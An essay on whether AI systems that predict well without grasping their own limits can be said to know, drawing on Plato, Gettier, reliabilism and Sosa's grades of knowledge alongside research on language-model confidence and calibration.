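# Can a system that predicts well without grasping its bounds be said to know? Calibration, causes and understanding in AI

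## What does it mean to predict well without grasping one's bounds?

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the study of knowledge, is how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. Plato raised the problem in the *Meno* around 380 BC. It has returned with AI systems, which answer many questions correctly but can sound just as sure when they are wrong. Such a system may be right most of the time without representing where it is likely to fail or what its answers are based on. Whether it knows anything depends partly on how it works and partly on what knowledge requires.

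In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Socrates asks Meno to imagine a man who knows the way to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, and leads others there. Another man has never made the journey but has a true opinion about which road to take, and he gets his party there too. True opinion therefore seems to guide action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the right way, while a man with right opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that a man whose opinion is right will go right for as long as he holds it. Meno then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than right opinion, or even consider them different.

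Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures ran off unless their owner tied them up. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, he says, but they "run away out of the human soul" until someone ties them down with "causal reasoning" (or "an account of the reason why", in the translation quoted in Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*). Once tied down, they become knowledge and stay put. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives this a practical reading. If the road to Larissa at first seems to head the wrong way, a man who knows the route will walk on, while a man with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back.

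But a stubborn man with a true opinion would also keep walking, and just as firmly if his opinion were false. So the tie must do more than keep an opinion in place.

### Bounds and grounds

The guide with only a true opinion may not know where that opinion is likely to fail him, and he may be unable to explain why this is the road. A predictor's *bounds* are the limits of its reliability, meaning which cases it is likely to get right and which wrong. An answer's *grounds* are the evidence, premises or assumptions on which it rests.

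"Red sky at night, sailor's delight" is a decent forecast in the North Atlantic, and Augustine and Smith explain why in *Red sky in the morning, sailor take warning*. Where air pressure is high, air sinks, which suppresses cloud and traps dust near the surface. The low sun looks red through a long stretch of this dusty air, so a red sunset means high pressure to the west. Between about 30 and 60 degrees of latitude, winds carry weather from west to east, so the fair weather is on its way. Nearer the equator, the prevailing winds blow from the east, and a red sunset would mean the fair weather is moving away. A sailor who trusts the adage as much there as at home has a good predictor but doesn't grasp its bounds.

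A shepherd who never leaves home can have the same problem. The Met Office's *Red sky at night and other weather lore* examines British sayings and finds that pine cones do open in dry air, that "rain before seven, fine by eleven" is far from reliable, and that no scientific evidence links cows lying down to rain. A shepherd who trusts all three equally will be right fairly often but will not know which predictions to rely on.

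Someone can also have some grasp of a method's bounds without knowing its grounds. A person who has kept a pine cone on the windowsill for years may have a fair idea of how often it predicts the weather correctly, without knowing that its scales respond to humidity. Babylonian astronomers were in a similar position. In the last seven centuries BC, they predicted eclipses from the cycles in which eclipses recur. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compares the predictions on their clay tablets with modern computation. All 61 solar predictions matched an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon, and the predicted times for lunar eclipses were typically accurate to just over an hour. The astronomers also recorded times for eclipses they did not expect to see, so they had some grasp of the method's bounds. But they read eclipses as omens,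 often of a king's death, and had no geometrical model of the Sun, Moon and Earth to explain why the cycles held. Their timing shows no sign of improvement over the whole period.

Someone who knows the grounds for a rule can usually work out its bounds. Anyone who knows that the sunset saying depends on westerly winds can work out, without sailing there, that it will fail in the tropics. A sailor who logged every failure might learn to distrust the saying south of 30 degrees and still not know why, and the log would be no help in waters it didn't cover.

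### What turns a true belief into knowledge

On nearly any account, knowing something takes at least a true belief that is not a lucky guess. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it is not prime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives an example of a lucky guess. Dylan, a card player who is fond of jacks, comes to believe that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. His belief turns out to be true, but he did not know it, because he had only a one in 32 chance of being right.

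The usual candidate for what Dylan lacks is justification. This gives the formula that most introductions to the subject start from, *justified true belief*. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. S has justification for believing P.

Sources disagree about how widely philosophers ever held this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most epistemologists endorsed it before 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls its supposed wide acceptance "a bit of a convenient fiction", because the view's critics did most to spell it out.

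A belief can be justified in this sense even if the person has never argued for it and could not. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend it. Likewise, a system's failure to explain an answer does not by itself show that the answer has no support. Reliabilists go further and count a belief as justified if it came from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say anything about the process.

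Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes two cases in which a belief meets all three conditions but is not knowledge. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he does not know he has them. His belief is true, he has strong evidence for it, and he has reasoned correctly from that evidence. Yet he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true, and his evidence is about the coins in Jones's.

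The argument assumes, as Gettier states, that a person can be justified in believing something false and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from a justified belief. Requiring evidence that guarantees the truth would block the case, but most epistemologists reject that requirement because almost no belief about the world would meet it.

Cases of this kind predate Gettier's 1963 paper. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right. That person gets a true belief about the time but does not know the time. In Russell's case and in Gettier's, the evidence and the fact coincide by accident. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the formula, but none has won wide acceptance, so there is no agreed checklist for deciding whether an AI system knows something.

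"Know" also has a looser sense. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count everyone who answers "Vienna", whatever their reasons for believing it. If that is all "know" means, passing a quiz is nearly enough for a machine to qualify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most philosophers who accept this lightweight sense also recognise a stronger one that requires justification. The stronger sense is the one worth debating here.

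### Getting it right and grasping why

Even the stronger sense concerns single facts, such as that this is the road or that an eclipse is coming. *Understanding* is a grasp of how facts depend on one another, and it shows in the ability to explain, infer and handle cases where the facts change. *Competence* is the ability to get things right. The Babylonian astronomers were highly competent at predicting eclipses but did not understand them.

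The philosopher Daniel Dennett, speaking to Big Think, used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what he saw as the shared lesson of Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. He thought comprehension is an effect of many competences working together. People tend to treat it as the source of competence, he said, which is why they send their children to university and look down on drill. If Dennett is right, a machine that starts with only competences may still come to comprehend. But a given set of competences may not amount to comprehension, and Dennett's phrase is not a test for when one does.

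Plato would probably have found it odd to separate knowledge from understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) notes that the Greek word *episteme* can be translated as either "knowledge" or "understanding", and Wolfsdorf's *Plato's Conception of Knowledge* (2020) argues that knowledge, in at least one of Plato's senses, requires explanation. A modern philosopher can say that the Babylonians knew an eclipse was coming but did not understand it. By the standard of the *Meno*, they look more like the soothsayers Socrates mentions there, who "utter many a true thing" and know nothing of what they say.

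### How a language model answers, and how sure it is

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1 and spread the rest over thousands of others. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

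Training begins with a vast body of text. For each token, the procedure computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.22 if *p* was 0.8, and 2.3 if *p* was 0.1. The procedure repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty. Nobody marks sentences as true or false at this stage. The model is trained to predict whatever people wrote, including their mistakes, though predicting it well requires a lot of factual information.

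Developers then train the model further on its own answers. The model writes several answers, people or an automatic check score them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. After this, the model's probabilities are no longer simply forecasts of what a person would write next.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods of estimating this confidence and sorts them into three kinds.

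- **Token probabilities.** Researchers read off how probable the model made the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, so that an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The score belongs to a form of words, and it can be low because the model might have phrased a sound answer differently.
- **The model's own statement.** In the experiments of *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question together with its own answer and has to give a number from 0 to 100 for how confident it is. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether the answer is true or false and reads the probability of the token for "true", which makes it a cross between a statement and a token probability.
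- **Agreement among repeated samples.** Researchers put the same question several times and count. If seven answers out of ten are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7.

These readings can differ for the same answer, and a single one can change with how researchers take it. Kim and Kang tested five fairly small open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed. The probability that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, where 0.5 is chance. Much of this change came from the instruction. When the comparison prompt asked for a short guess instead of just giving the question, the ranking measure moved by only about 0.05. Still, a researcher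 who reports a model's token confidence without the prompt omits something that can change the result.

Agreement between repeated answers has a different weakness, which is that a model can make the same mistake every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and drew three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them every extra answer repeated the mistake. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. These numbers are tiny, but the mechanism is plausible, since a mistake that training has firmly fixed will come out the same way each time. The models' stated confidence did much better here, scoring a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time. Kim and Kang's models managed only about 70% on a broader mix of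 questions, so the result may not generalize. Stated confidence also moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average when Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers in equivalent words.

A confidence figure, then, is a clue to whether a system registers its bounds only to the extent that it rises and falls with the system's accuracy. The case of the guide raises four questions about AI. The first is whether such systems do register their bounds. The second is what knowledge requires, and in particular whether a guide who is reliably right needs anything more. The third is about causes and grounds. A system that has learned which things go together may have no more idea why than the sailor with the red sky, and it may be unable to say what its answers rest on. The fourth is whether a system that gives the right answers, and perhaps the right explanations too, understands what they are about.

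## Is being reliably right enough for knowledge?

Suppose the guide who has never been to Larissa has a knack for picking the right road that almost never fails, but he does not know he has it and could not explain it. A reliabilist would say his belief about the road is still justified, because the knack is reliable. If the belief is also true, and not true by a Gettier-style accident, he knows the way. A system that predicts well without grasping its bounds is in much the same position, so reliabilism is the theory under which it most easily counts as knowing.

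### Thermometers and processes

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong gave an early version of the view that being reliably right is enough for knowledge in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. His account covers beliefs that people do not infer from other beliefs, such as those about what is in front of them. As quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013), his condition is that there must be a "law-like connection" between a person's believing p and the fact that makes p true, such that, given the belief, p must be the case. Armstrong does not expect believers to measure their own accuracy, any more than people expect it of a thermometer.

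His condition is strict, though. If having the belief has to guarantee its truth, a method that is wrong one time in twenty does not qualify, unless some narrower description picks out cases in which it is never wrong. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, requires less. He observes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified ones, and he attributes the difference to how often they lead to error. He defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs, such as what reaches the eye, into beliefs, and its reliability as its tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He sets no minimum reliability but says that it need not be perfect. His theory has two main principles.

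1. If a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input directly produces S's belief in p, that belief is justified.
2. If a process that does take beliefs as input directly produces S's belief in p, that belief is justified provided that the input beliefs are justified and the process is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true.

Neither principle requires S to know anything about the process. Goldman omits this requirement on purpose, because someone may learn a fact from compelling evidence, forget the evidence, and still be justified in believing the fact, even if they can't defend the belief when asked. He also wants his theory to allow that animals and young children have justified beliefs. For a justified belief to be knowledge, he requires that it be true and meet whatever other conditions are needed to exclude Gettier cases. The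 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a simpler version, in which knowledge is just true belief from a reliable process.

A neural network that names birds from photographs might be right 97 times in 100 but output only a name, with no indication of which photographs it is likely to get wrong. Whether such outputs are beliefs is a separate question, but if we assume for now that they are, the network satisfies the first principle every time. Whenever it is right and not by luck, it knows what bird is in the picture, even though it has no information about its own reliability.

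### Norman and Truetemp

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour thought this was far too generous. In the book on which Hauptli lectures, he develops his objection through a series of imagined clairvoyants, each of whom correctly believes that the President is in New York. Samantha ignores good evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. A reliabilist can answer these three cases by requiring that the believer have no contrary evidence.

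BonJour (1980) imagines Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. Norman comes to believe through clairvoyance that the President is in New York, and he has no other evidence either way. BonJour's intuition is that Norman's belief is not justified and so is not knowledge. He supports this with a dilemma (Beddor 2026, *Reliabilism and its Rivals*). If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it. If he does not, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to give up his belief that the President is in New York.

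The case rests on the principle that reliability cannot make up for a belief being unreasonable from the believer's own standpoint. Philosophers call a theory *internalist* if it requires the believer to have access to what supports a belief, and *externalist* if it does not. BonJour bases his internalism partly on a duty to reflect critically on one's beliefs, but he also gives an argument about betting. Suppose Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If he had to bet on either this belief or his clairvoyant belief about the President, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance never fails. Someone who knew about his power could treat him like a thermometer and bet on the President, but Norman can't do this because he doesn't know he has the power.

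Keith Lehrer's example more or less puts Armstrong's thermometer inside a man's head. In the passage that *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes from Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge*, an experimental surgeon implants a device in a patient called Mr Truetemp. Its tip, no larger than a pinhead, sits unnoticed on his scalp and senses the temperature, and the device makes him think of that temperature. In Beddor's telling, nobody tells Truetemp any of this, and one day he finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, which he believes without ever checking. Lehrer concludes that he does not know the temperature. *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge*, by Mason, quotes the principle Lehrer draws from such cases, that externalists describe how someone can possess information that remains "opaque" to them, and that possessing information falls short of knowledge.

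Hauptli cites a reply to these intuitions by the philosopher Robert Fogelin. Most people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. They have never reflected on the sense they use to do this, and anyone who thinks there are only five senses holds a view that rules it out. Yet nobody calls them irresponsible. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, likewise argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of epistemic responsibility. It is even harder to claim that a network has a duty to reflect, because nobody can sensibly blame a network for failing to do so.

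The betting argument does not depend on blame, and it carries over to machines quite well. A system that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones cannot decide which to act on. But the argument may show only that Norman cannot make full use of what he knows. A person who has forgotten where she learned a date might also hesitate to bet on it, but may still know it.

The reaction to Norman may also come from readers' habits. On one proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by whether its source resembles something on either list. Clairvoyance resembles extra-sensory perception, which is on most people's unreliable list, so they call Norman unjustified even after hearing that he is never wrong. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* raises a similar difficulty for Truetemp,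 arguing that the story leaves so much out that readers fill in his situation wrongly. Intuitions about whether a chatbot knows things are probably no steadier, since few people have settled whether they consider it reliable.

### What the replies imply for a trained network

Goldman anticipated part of the problem. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are almost all mistaken. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing the memories, which are sound. Goldman thinks these beliefs are unjustified, so he adds a *no-defeater condition*: a belief is justified only if the believer had no reliable process available that he could have also used and that would have led him to give up the belief. Available processes include recalling evidence and working out what it implies, but not searching for new evidence.

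BonJour thought Norman would pass this test because he has no contrary evidence. Goldman disagreed in 1986, in a passage that Beddor quotes. He argued that a clairvoyant man would have noticed that beliefs he couldn't explain kept turning out to be true. Norman has noticed nothing like this, which Goldman took as evidence against his having the power. Beddor tests this explanation on Baby Norman, a clairvoyant infant who believes that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to notice such a pattern, and Beddor is inclined to think his belief is justified.

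The bird network is in the same position as Baby Norman. It takes in only photographs, so it has no process by which evidence that it is often wrong could change an answer, and nothing can defeat its beliefs. A language model can take in a note saying that its answers on some topic are usually wrong. If it has a reliable way of using the note but answers as before, its answers on that topic lose their justification. On this view, the bird network ranks above the language model because it cannot use evidence about its own reliability. A reliabilist can fairly reply that people also hold adults to standards they do not apply to infants, but this is still a strange way to rank two machines.

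The condition also has a technical fault, which Beddor illustrates with an example. Dina sees a red sculpture at an art exhibition. A member of staff, Steph, tells her that it is a white one under red lights, but then the curator explains that Steph has confused two exhibits. Dina should be able to trust her eyes again. But believing Steph is still a generally reliable process available to her, and using it would make her drop the belief that the sculpture is red, so on Goldman's condition that belief remains unjustified.

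Alvin Plantinga looks to design instead. He uses the word *warrant* for whatever has to be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. As Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, sets out, a belief has warrant on his view if and only if

1. the faculties that produce it are functioning properly,
2. the environment is sufficiently like the one that their design is for,
3. the relevant part of the design plan has the production of true beliefs as its purpose, and
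4. the plan is a good one, so that a belief produced this way in that sort of environment has a high objective probability of being true.

Plantinga had a divine designer in mind, while Ruth Millikan, who wrote about proper function before him, explained it by evolution. Neither version clearly excludes Truetemp. Discussing a closely related view, Beddor points out that a device can get its function from its maker's intentions, as a fuel gauge does. The surgeon built the implant to report the temperature accurately, and it does. To exclude Truetemp, a defender of either version would have to insist that the implant is not part of his own design.

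The third condition has some force for a network, because it has human designers and we can ask what they designed it for. Beddor cites Larry Wright's test, on which a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. By that test, the abilities a language model gains in its first round of training are there because they predicted what people wrote, and any true answers are a by-product. Later training changes this only in some areas. If an automatic check rewarded correct answers in arithmetic, the model's arithmetic abilities are there partly because they produced true answers. If the reward came from people's ratings, the abilities it rewarded are there because they produced answers people liked. So the same model might have warrant for its sums and none for its account of somebody's life, even if it were equally reliable on both.

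Jack Lyons keeps reliability but holds that only *primal systems* can justify a belief without inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a primal system's outputs do not come from a train of reasoning open to introspection, and the system develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Vision qualifies, but Truetemp's implant does not because it is neither learned nor innate. Lyons assumes that Norman's power is also some recent oddity, and contrasts him with Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance and whose beliefs he thinks are justified.

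A trained network does surprisingly well by this standard. It develops by learning, within an architecture that engineers fixed beforehand, which is at least a rough counterpart to innate constraints. When it answers immediately, it has no train of reasoning to inspect. When a model writes out its working first, the answer is an inference, and Goldman's second principle requires the steps to be justified as well. A temperature sensor that engineers wired into the same machine would fail Lyons's test, however accurate it was. Beddor doubts that origins matter this much. Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon is born without the family faculty, but radioactive waste gives her an even better one an hour later, and Beddor thinks her beliefs are just as justified as Nyrmoon's.

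A last group of replies borrows from *evidentialism*, the view that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Juan Comesaña proposed that a belief must come from a reliable process based on evidence that the believer has, and Norman appears to have none. But if a particular ringing in his ears accompanied each correct vision, Beddor sees no clear reason why the ringing would not count as evidence. Evidence also cannot support a belief merely by being a reliable sign that it is true. Comesaña came to accept this because of cases like that of a trainee doctor whose patient has symptoms that only one disease causes. The trainee has never learned the connection, so the symptoms do not support the diagnosis for him, even though it would be certain to be correct. A network trained on patient records would be an awkward intermediate case, because it would respond to the connection,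 unlike the trainee, but would not understand why it holds.

Beddor's own hybrid, *Reasons Reliabilism*, defines reasons by reliability. Leaving aside inference, a person's state, such as a visual experience, is a reason to believe p if a reliable process available to that person tends to lead from the state to a belief in p. The belief is justified if it rests on such a reason and nothing ultimately defeats that reason. A defeater is another reason, either to think p is false or to think that one's reasons for p do not indicate the truth. The curator's explanation defeats Steph's remark, so Dina is justified again. Norman's clairvoyance gives him a reason, but his general experience of the world defeats it.

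For a language model, the wording of a question could be a reason for its answer, and a warning could defeat that reason, but only if the model can reliably move from the warning to a doubt. Beddor's view also requires little of the bird network, since a system must only not disregard evidence about its bounds that it is able to handle, and need not know the bounds themselves.

### One model, several reliabilities

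Reliabilists still have to say which type of process produced a given belief. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this *generality problem* in 1998, though Goldman had raised it himself. In their example, Smith glances outside on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and concludes that one is growing near his home. The process he used was perception, but it was also vision, vision in good light, and the sighting of a maple on a sunny afternoon. Each of these types has its own success rate, and nothing so far settles which rate determines whether Smith is justified.

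A language model might correctly answer 95% of questions about famous people and 40% of questions about obscure ones. It correctly gives Marie Curie's birth year as 1867, and happens to be right about a forgotten botanist's too. If a share *f* of the questions are about famous people, its overall accuracy is 0.95*f* + 0.40(1 − *f*). Goldman names no threshold for justification, so this example uses 80%.

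| Process type | Reliability | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about people, nine in ten of them famous | 89.5% | Yes |
| Answering questions about people, half of them famous | 67.5% | No |
| Answering questions about famous people | 95% | Yes |
| Answering questions about obscure people | 40% | No |
| Answering this exact question, always in the same way | 100% or 0% | Only if the answer is right |

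The model is justified about the botanist by the first row, although it gets most questions of that kind wrong. It is not justified about Curie by the second row, because too many other users are asking about botanists. The overall figure passes 80% once about 73% of the questions concern famous people, so a change in the audience alone could mean that the model no longer knows something. The last row is no better, because by that standard every correct answer is justified, including lucky guesses.

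Goldman suggested that the relevant processes are *content-neutral*, meaning that they can take inputs on any subject. He wanted to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. But this restriction also seems to rule out sorting the model's answers by the person they are about, so the model would have a single reliability figure covering all its answers.

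Others appeal to common sense. Beddor describes a study by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how the characters had reached their conclusions. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb, and other participants' ratings of reliability and of justification were closely correlated. This agreement is encouraging when the beliefs are people's, but the natural verb for the model might be "remembered" for both Curie and the botanist, which would again group the two cases together.

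Lyons has the most promising answer for machines. He identifies the process with the algorithm the mind is running and any variables that systematically affect it, such as lighting and attention in vision. For a language model, one such variable could be how often a person comes up in the training text. If so, the difference between 95% and 40% reflects how the model works rather than how someone chooses to describe it. Fame comes in degrees, however, so reliability would change gradually with it instead of dividing into two classes. Each further variable also narrows the types and brings them closer to the last row of the table.

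### Does it matter who can draw the line?

Fixing the process type means working out which cases belong together and how often the model gets them right. A researcher with a few thousand scored answers could do this and find roughly where the model stops being reliable, but the model cannot if it has no representation of its bounds. It produces a year for Curie and a year for the botanist in the same way and in the same tone.

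Goldman would say that a system can know without grasping its bounds, since a person "can know without knowing that he knows". A bird that sees well by day and poorly at dusk can know where the seeds are at noon without any notion of dusk. By the same reasoning, the model knows when Curie was born but not when the botanist was, whether or not anyone has identified where it stops being reliable. Ernest Sosa would call this kind of knowledge animal knowledge, which he distinguishes from reflective knowledge, as Mason explains.

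An example that Goldman himself used in 1976 raises a complication. Henry drives through countryside full of barn fronts that look real from the road, and happens to point at the only real barn. His eyesight is fine and he is right that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he could easily have pointed at a fake. The model's answer about Curie is not much like this, because it would not easily have been wrong about her, however many botanists it gets wrong. But Oliveira quotes a broader requirement from Timothy Williamson, that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong "in a similar case". Darwin and Einstein are cases similar to Curie, and the model does well on them. For a moderately famous person, the similar cases include many that the model gets wrong, so even a correct answer may fall short of knowledge. Having bounds is therefore enough for the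 model to know things that fall well inside them, but it may know less near the edge, and it has no way of telling which answers fall there.

If the model also attaches a confidence to its answers, its inability to tell where it is reliable becomes a problem even by the reliabilist's own standard. Beddor discusses a proposal by Weng Hong Tang that a confidence of 0.95 is justified only if beliefs held on the same ground are true about 95% of the time. Suppose the model is 0.95 confident about both birth years, half of its questions concern famous people, and it gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the rest. If the two answers rest on different grounds, 0.95 is justified for Curie but far too high for the botanist. If they rest on the same ground, the justified confidence is 0.675, and the model is overconfident about both.

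## Does a knower have to know where its knowledge ends?

On Ernest Sosa's view, a model that cannot assess its own reliability may still know Marie Curie's birth year, but not as well as a person who can also tell which of their answers about scientists to trust.

### Shots and beliefs

Sosa treats a belief as an attempt to reach the truth and assesses it like any other attempt, such as an archer's shot. Carter and McKenna explain his terms in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*.

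- A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, and a belief is accurate if it is true.
- A shot or belief is *adroit* if it comes from the exercise of a competence.
- It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit.
- It is *fully apt* if the person's competent and correct judgement that it would be apt also guided them in making it.

Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back on target. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the hit was due to the wind. Gettier's Smith is in much the same position, since he reasons well but is right by luck.

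Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*. His account of the higher grade, *reflective knowledge*, has changed. In 1991 he required some understanding of how the belief came about and how it fits with the person's other beliefs. In 2007 he required a second apt belief, namely that the first is apt. More recently he has added that the second belief must guide the first, and he calls the result "knowing full well". An archer might correctly judge that her shot would hit and then toss a coin to decide whether to take it. If she shoots and hits, her shot is apt but not fully apt, because her judgement did not guide it.

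Sosa's basketball example separates the two grades. A player is reliable up to seven metres from the basket but doesn't know where her range ends, and she shoots just as readily from a little farther out. She shoots from 6.9 metres and scores. The shot is apt because she seldom misses at that distance. But she could easily have been standing at 7.1 metres, and she would have shot from there too. Carter reports in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing* that, in Sosa's terms, her shot is safe on the first order but not on the second. A coach could fairly criticise her for taking it even though it went in. A teammate who shoots from the same spot because she can tell it is within her range makes a fully apt shot.

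A language model that answers correctly about a moderately famous chemist is like the first player if it would have answered just as readily about an obscure one. Under Williamson's requirement about similar cases, the model might have no knowledge at all, but Sosa would say it has animal knowledge and lacks only the higher grade.

His reason for treating the two grades differently comes from what a competence consists of. A driver's competence includes her skill, which she keeps even when asleep. It also includes being in the right shape, awake and sober, and in the right situation, with a working car and a decent road. All of these must be in place when she drives, but it doesn't matter if one of them could easily have been missing. A basketball player in a calm indoor arena shoots aptly even if high winds would have spoiled her shots at every other court where she might have played. So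 Henry, who happens to point at the only real barn among the fakes, has animal knowledge that it is a barn.

Hilary Kornblith, a persistent critic of Sosa, objects that if Henry's precarious situation does not spoil his belief about the barn, it should not spoil his belief that his eyes are serving him well either. Carter and McKenna reply that judging one's own competence consists in being able to tell whether it is present. Henry lacks that ability here, because he would have noticed nothing unusual in front of a fake. He can exercise his competence to recognise barns without being able to detect its absence.

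The same distinction applies to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond accurately to things they are not aware of seeing. Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, says that the beliefs of a blindsighter who is unaware of this ability have animal standing but still fall short. He could say the same of Norman, the unwitting clairvoyant, which might explain why philosophers disagree about whether Norman knows anything.

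Sosa also connects second-order assessment with declining to answer. Anyone who considers a question can affirm, deny or suspend judgement. To suspend judgement properly, they have to assess whether their skill, shape and situation make a correct answer likely enough. A bird-naming network that outputs nothing because its camera is broken has not suspended judgement in this sense. Experiments on abstention test how well AI models can suspend judgement.

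Sosa says the assessment can be quick and subconscious. Grimm (2014), in *The Value of Reflection*, warns that reflective knowledge would then come very easily, since young children and many animals probably monitor their own reliability in a similar way. This higher grade of knowledge would be less of an achievement, but also easier for a machine to reach. An internal signal might be enough if it tracked the risk of error and determined whether the machine answered.

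### When the knower thinks it is guessing

Sosa extends the basketball example to an eye test. He reads down the chart until the letters are so small that he thinks he is guessing, but year after year he gets those letters right. He counts these answers as a low form of animal knowledge, because his eyesight explains why they are correct.

Carter doubts that the eye test resembles the shot. The player has no view about where her range ends, while the man at the chart believes he is guessing. This belief gives him a reason to distrust his answers, and Carter argues that it prevents them from being knowledge. Carter compares two people who sort chicks by sex equally well, though neither can say how. He allows that the one who believes her verdicts has animal knowledge, but denies that the one who sincerely says she is guessing does.

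On Carter's view, then, a system with no information about its reliability can know more than an equally accurate one that underrates itself. People treat each other this way. Someone who says "I'm only guessing, but 1867" has told their listener not to rely on the date. A poor grasp of one's bounds can therefore be worse than none. If a model's internal estimate wrongly marks its good answers as guesses, the model could lack knowledge it would otherwise have had.

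### Does reflection add anything?

Kornblith also denies that reflective knowledge is a second kind of knowledge. He invents "consultative knowledge", which a person has after checking a matter with friends. Consulting friends is a real and often useful process, but nobody thinks it creates a new kind of knowledge, and Kornblith sees no better reason to think that reflection does. He adds that if reflective knowledge is just an apt belief about an apt belief, it is animal knowledge "twice over".

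Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, replies that reflection deserves its own category because it is a general skill, which people apply to perception, memory and testimony alike. Carter and McKenna disagree, because consulting people well is a skill too. They appeal instead to the way one belief can guide another. Two apt beliefs held side by side would just be two cases of animal knowledge, but in knowing full well the second belief helps produce the first, which answers the complaint about doubling. Whether this is a new kind of knowledge or a better-managed case of the old one matters less here, since either would be an improvement on the player who doesn't know her range.

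Kornblith also disputes that reflection improves knowledge. He thinks it could do so only by making beliefs more reliable, and he cites evidence that it usually doesn't, because people are bad at identifying what caused their beliefs. For instance, the colours of campaign materials influence how trustworthy politicians seem, but a voter who reflects on why she trusts a politician won't notice that influence and is more likely to make up a flattering justification. Carter and McKenna consider the evidence unsettled. They cite contrary findings collected by Declan Smithies, including one that putting one's reasoning into words helps with solving problems.

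But Kornblith's evidence is about finding the causes of a belief, and a person can learn the bounds of a method without doing that. Perrine notes that a driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice that the car is running badly and take it to a mechanic. Similarly, someone may realise that much of what John tells her turns out to be false, and start to discount it, without any insight into her own mind or John's. A sailor who logs the failures of the red-sky saying doesn't need such insight either.

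Kornblith also argues from an ideal agent who is perfectly reliable and never reflects. If this agent lacks nothing, reflection has no value of its own. Carter and McKenna answer that the agent would still lack truths about itself, and perhaps understanding. A simpler answer is that a perfectly reliable agent has no bounds to grasp. Every other agent does, so the example is little help in deciding whether such agents should know where their bounds are.

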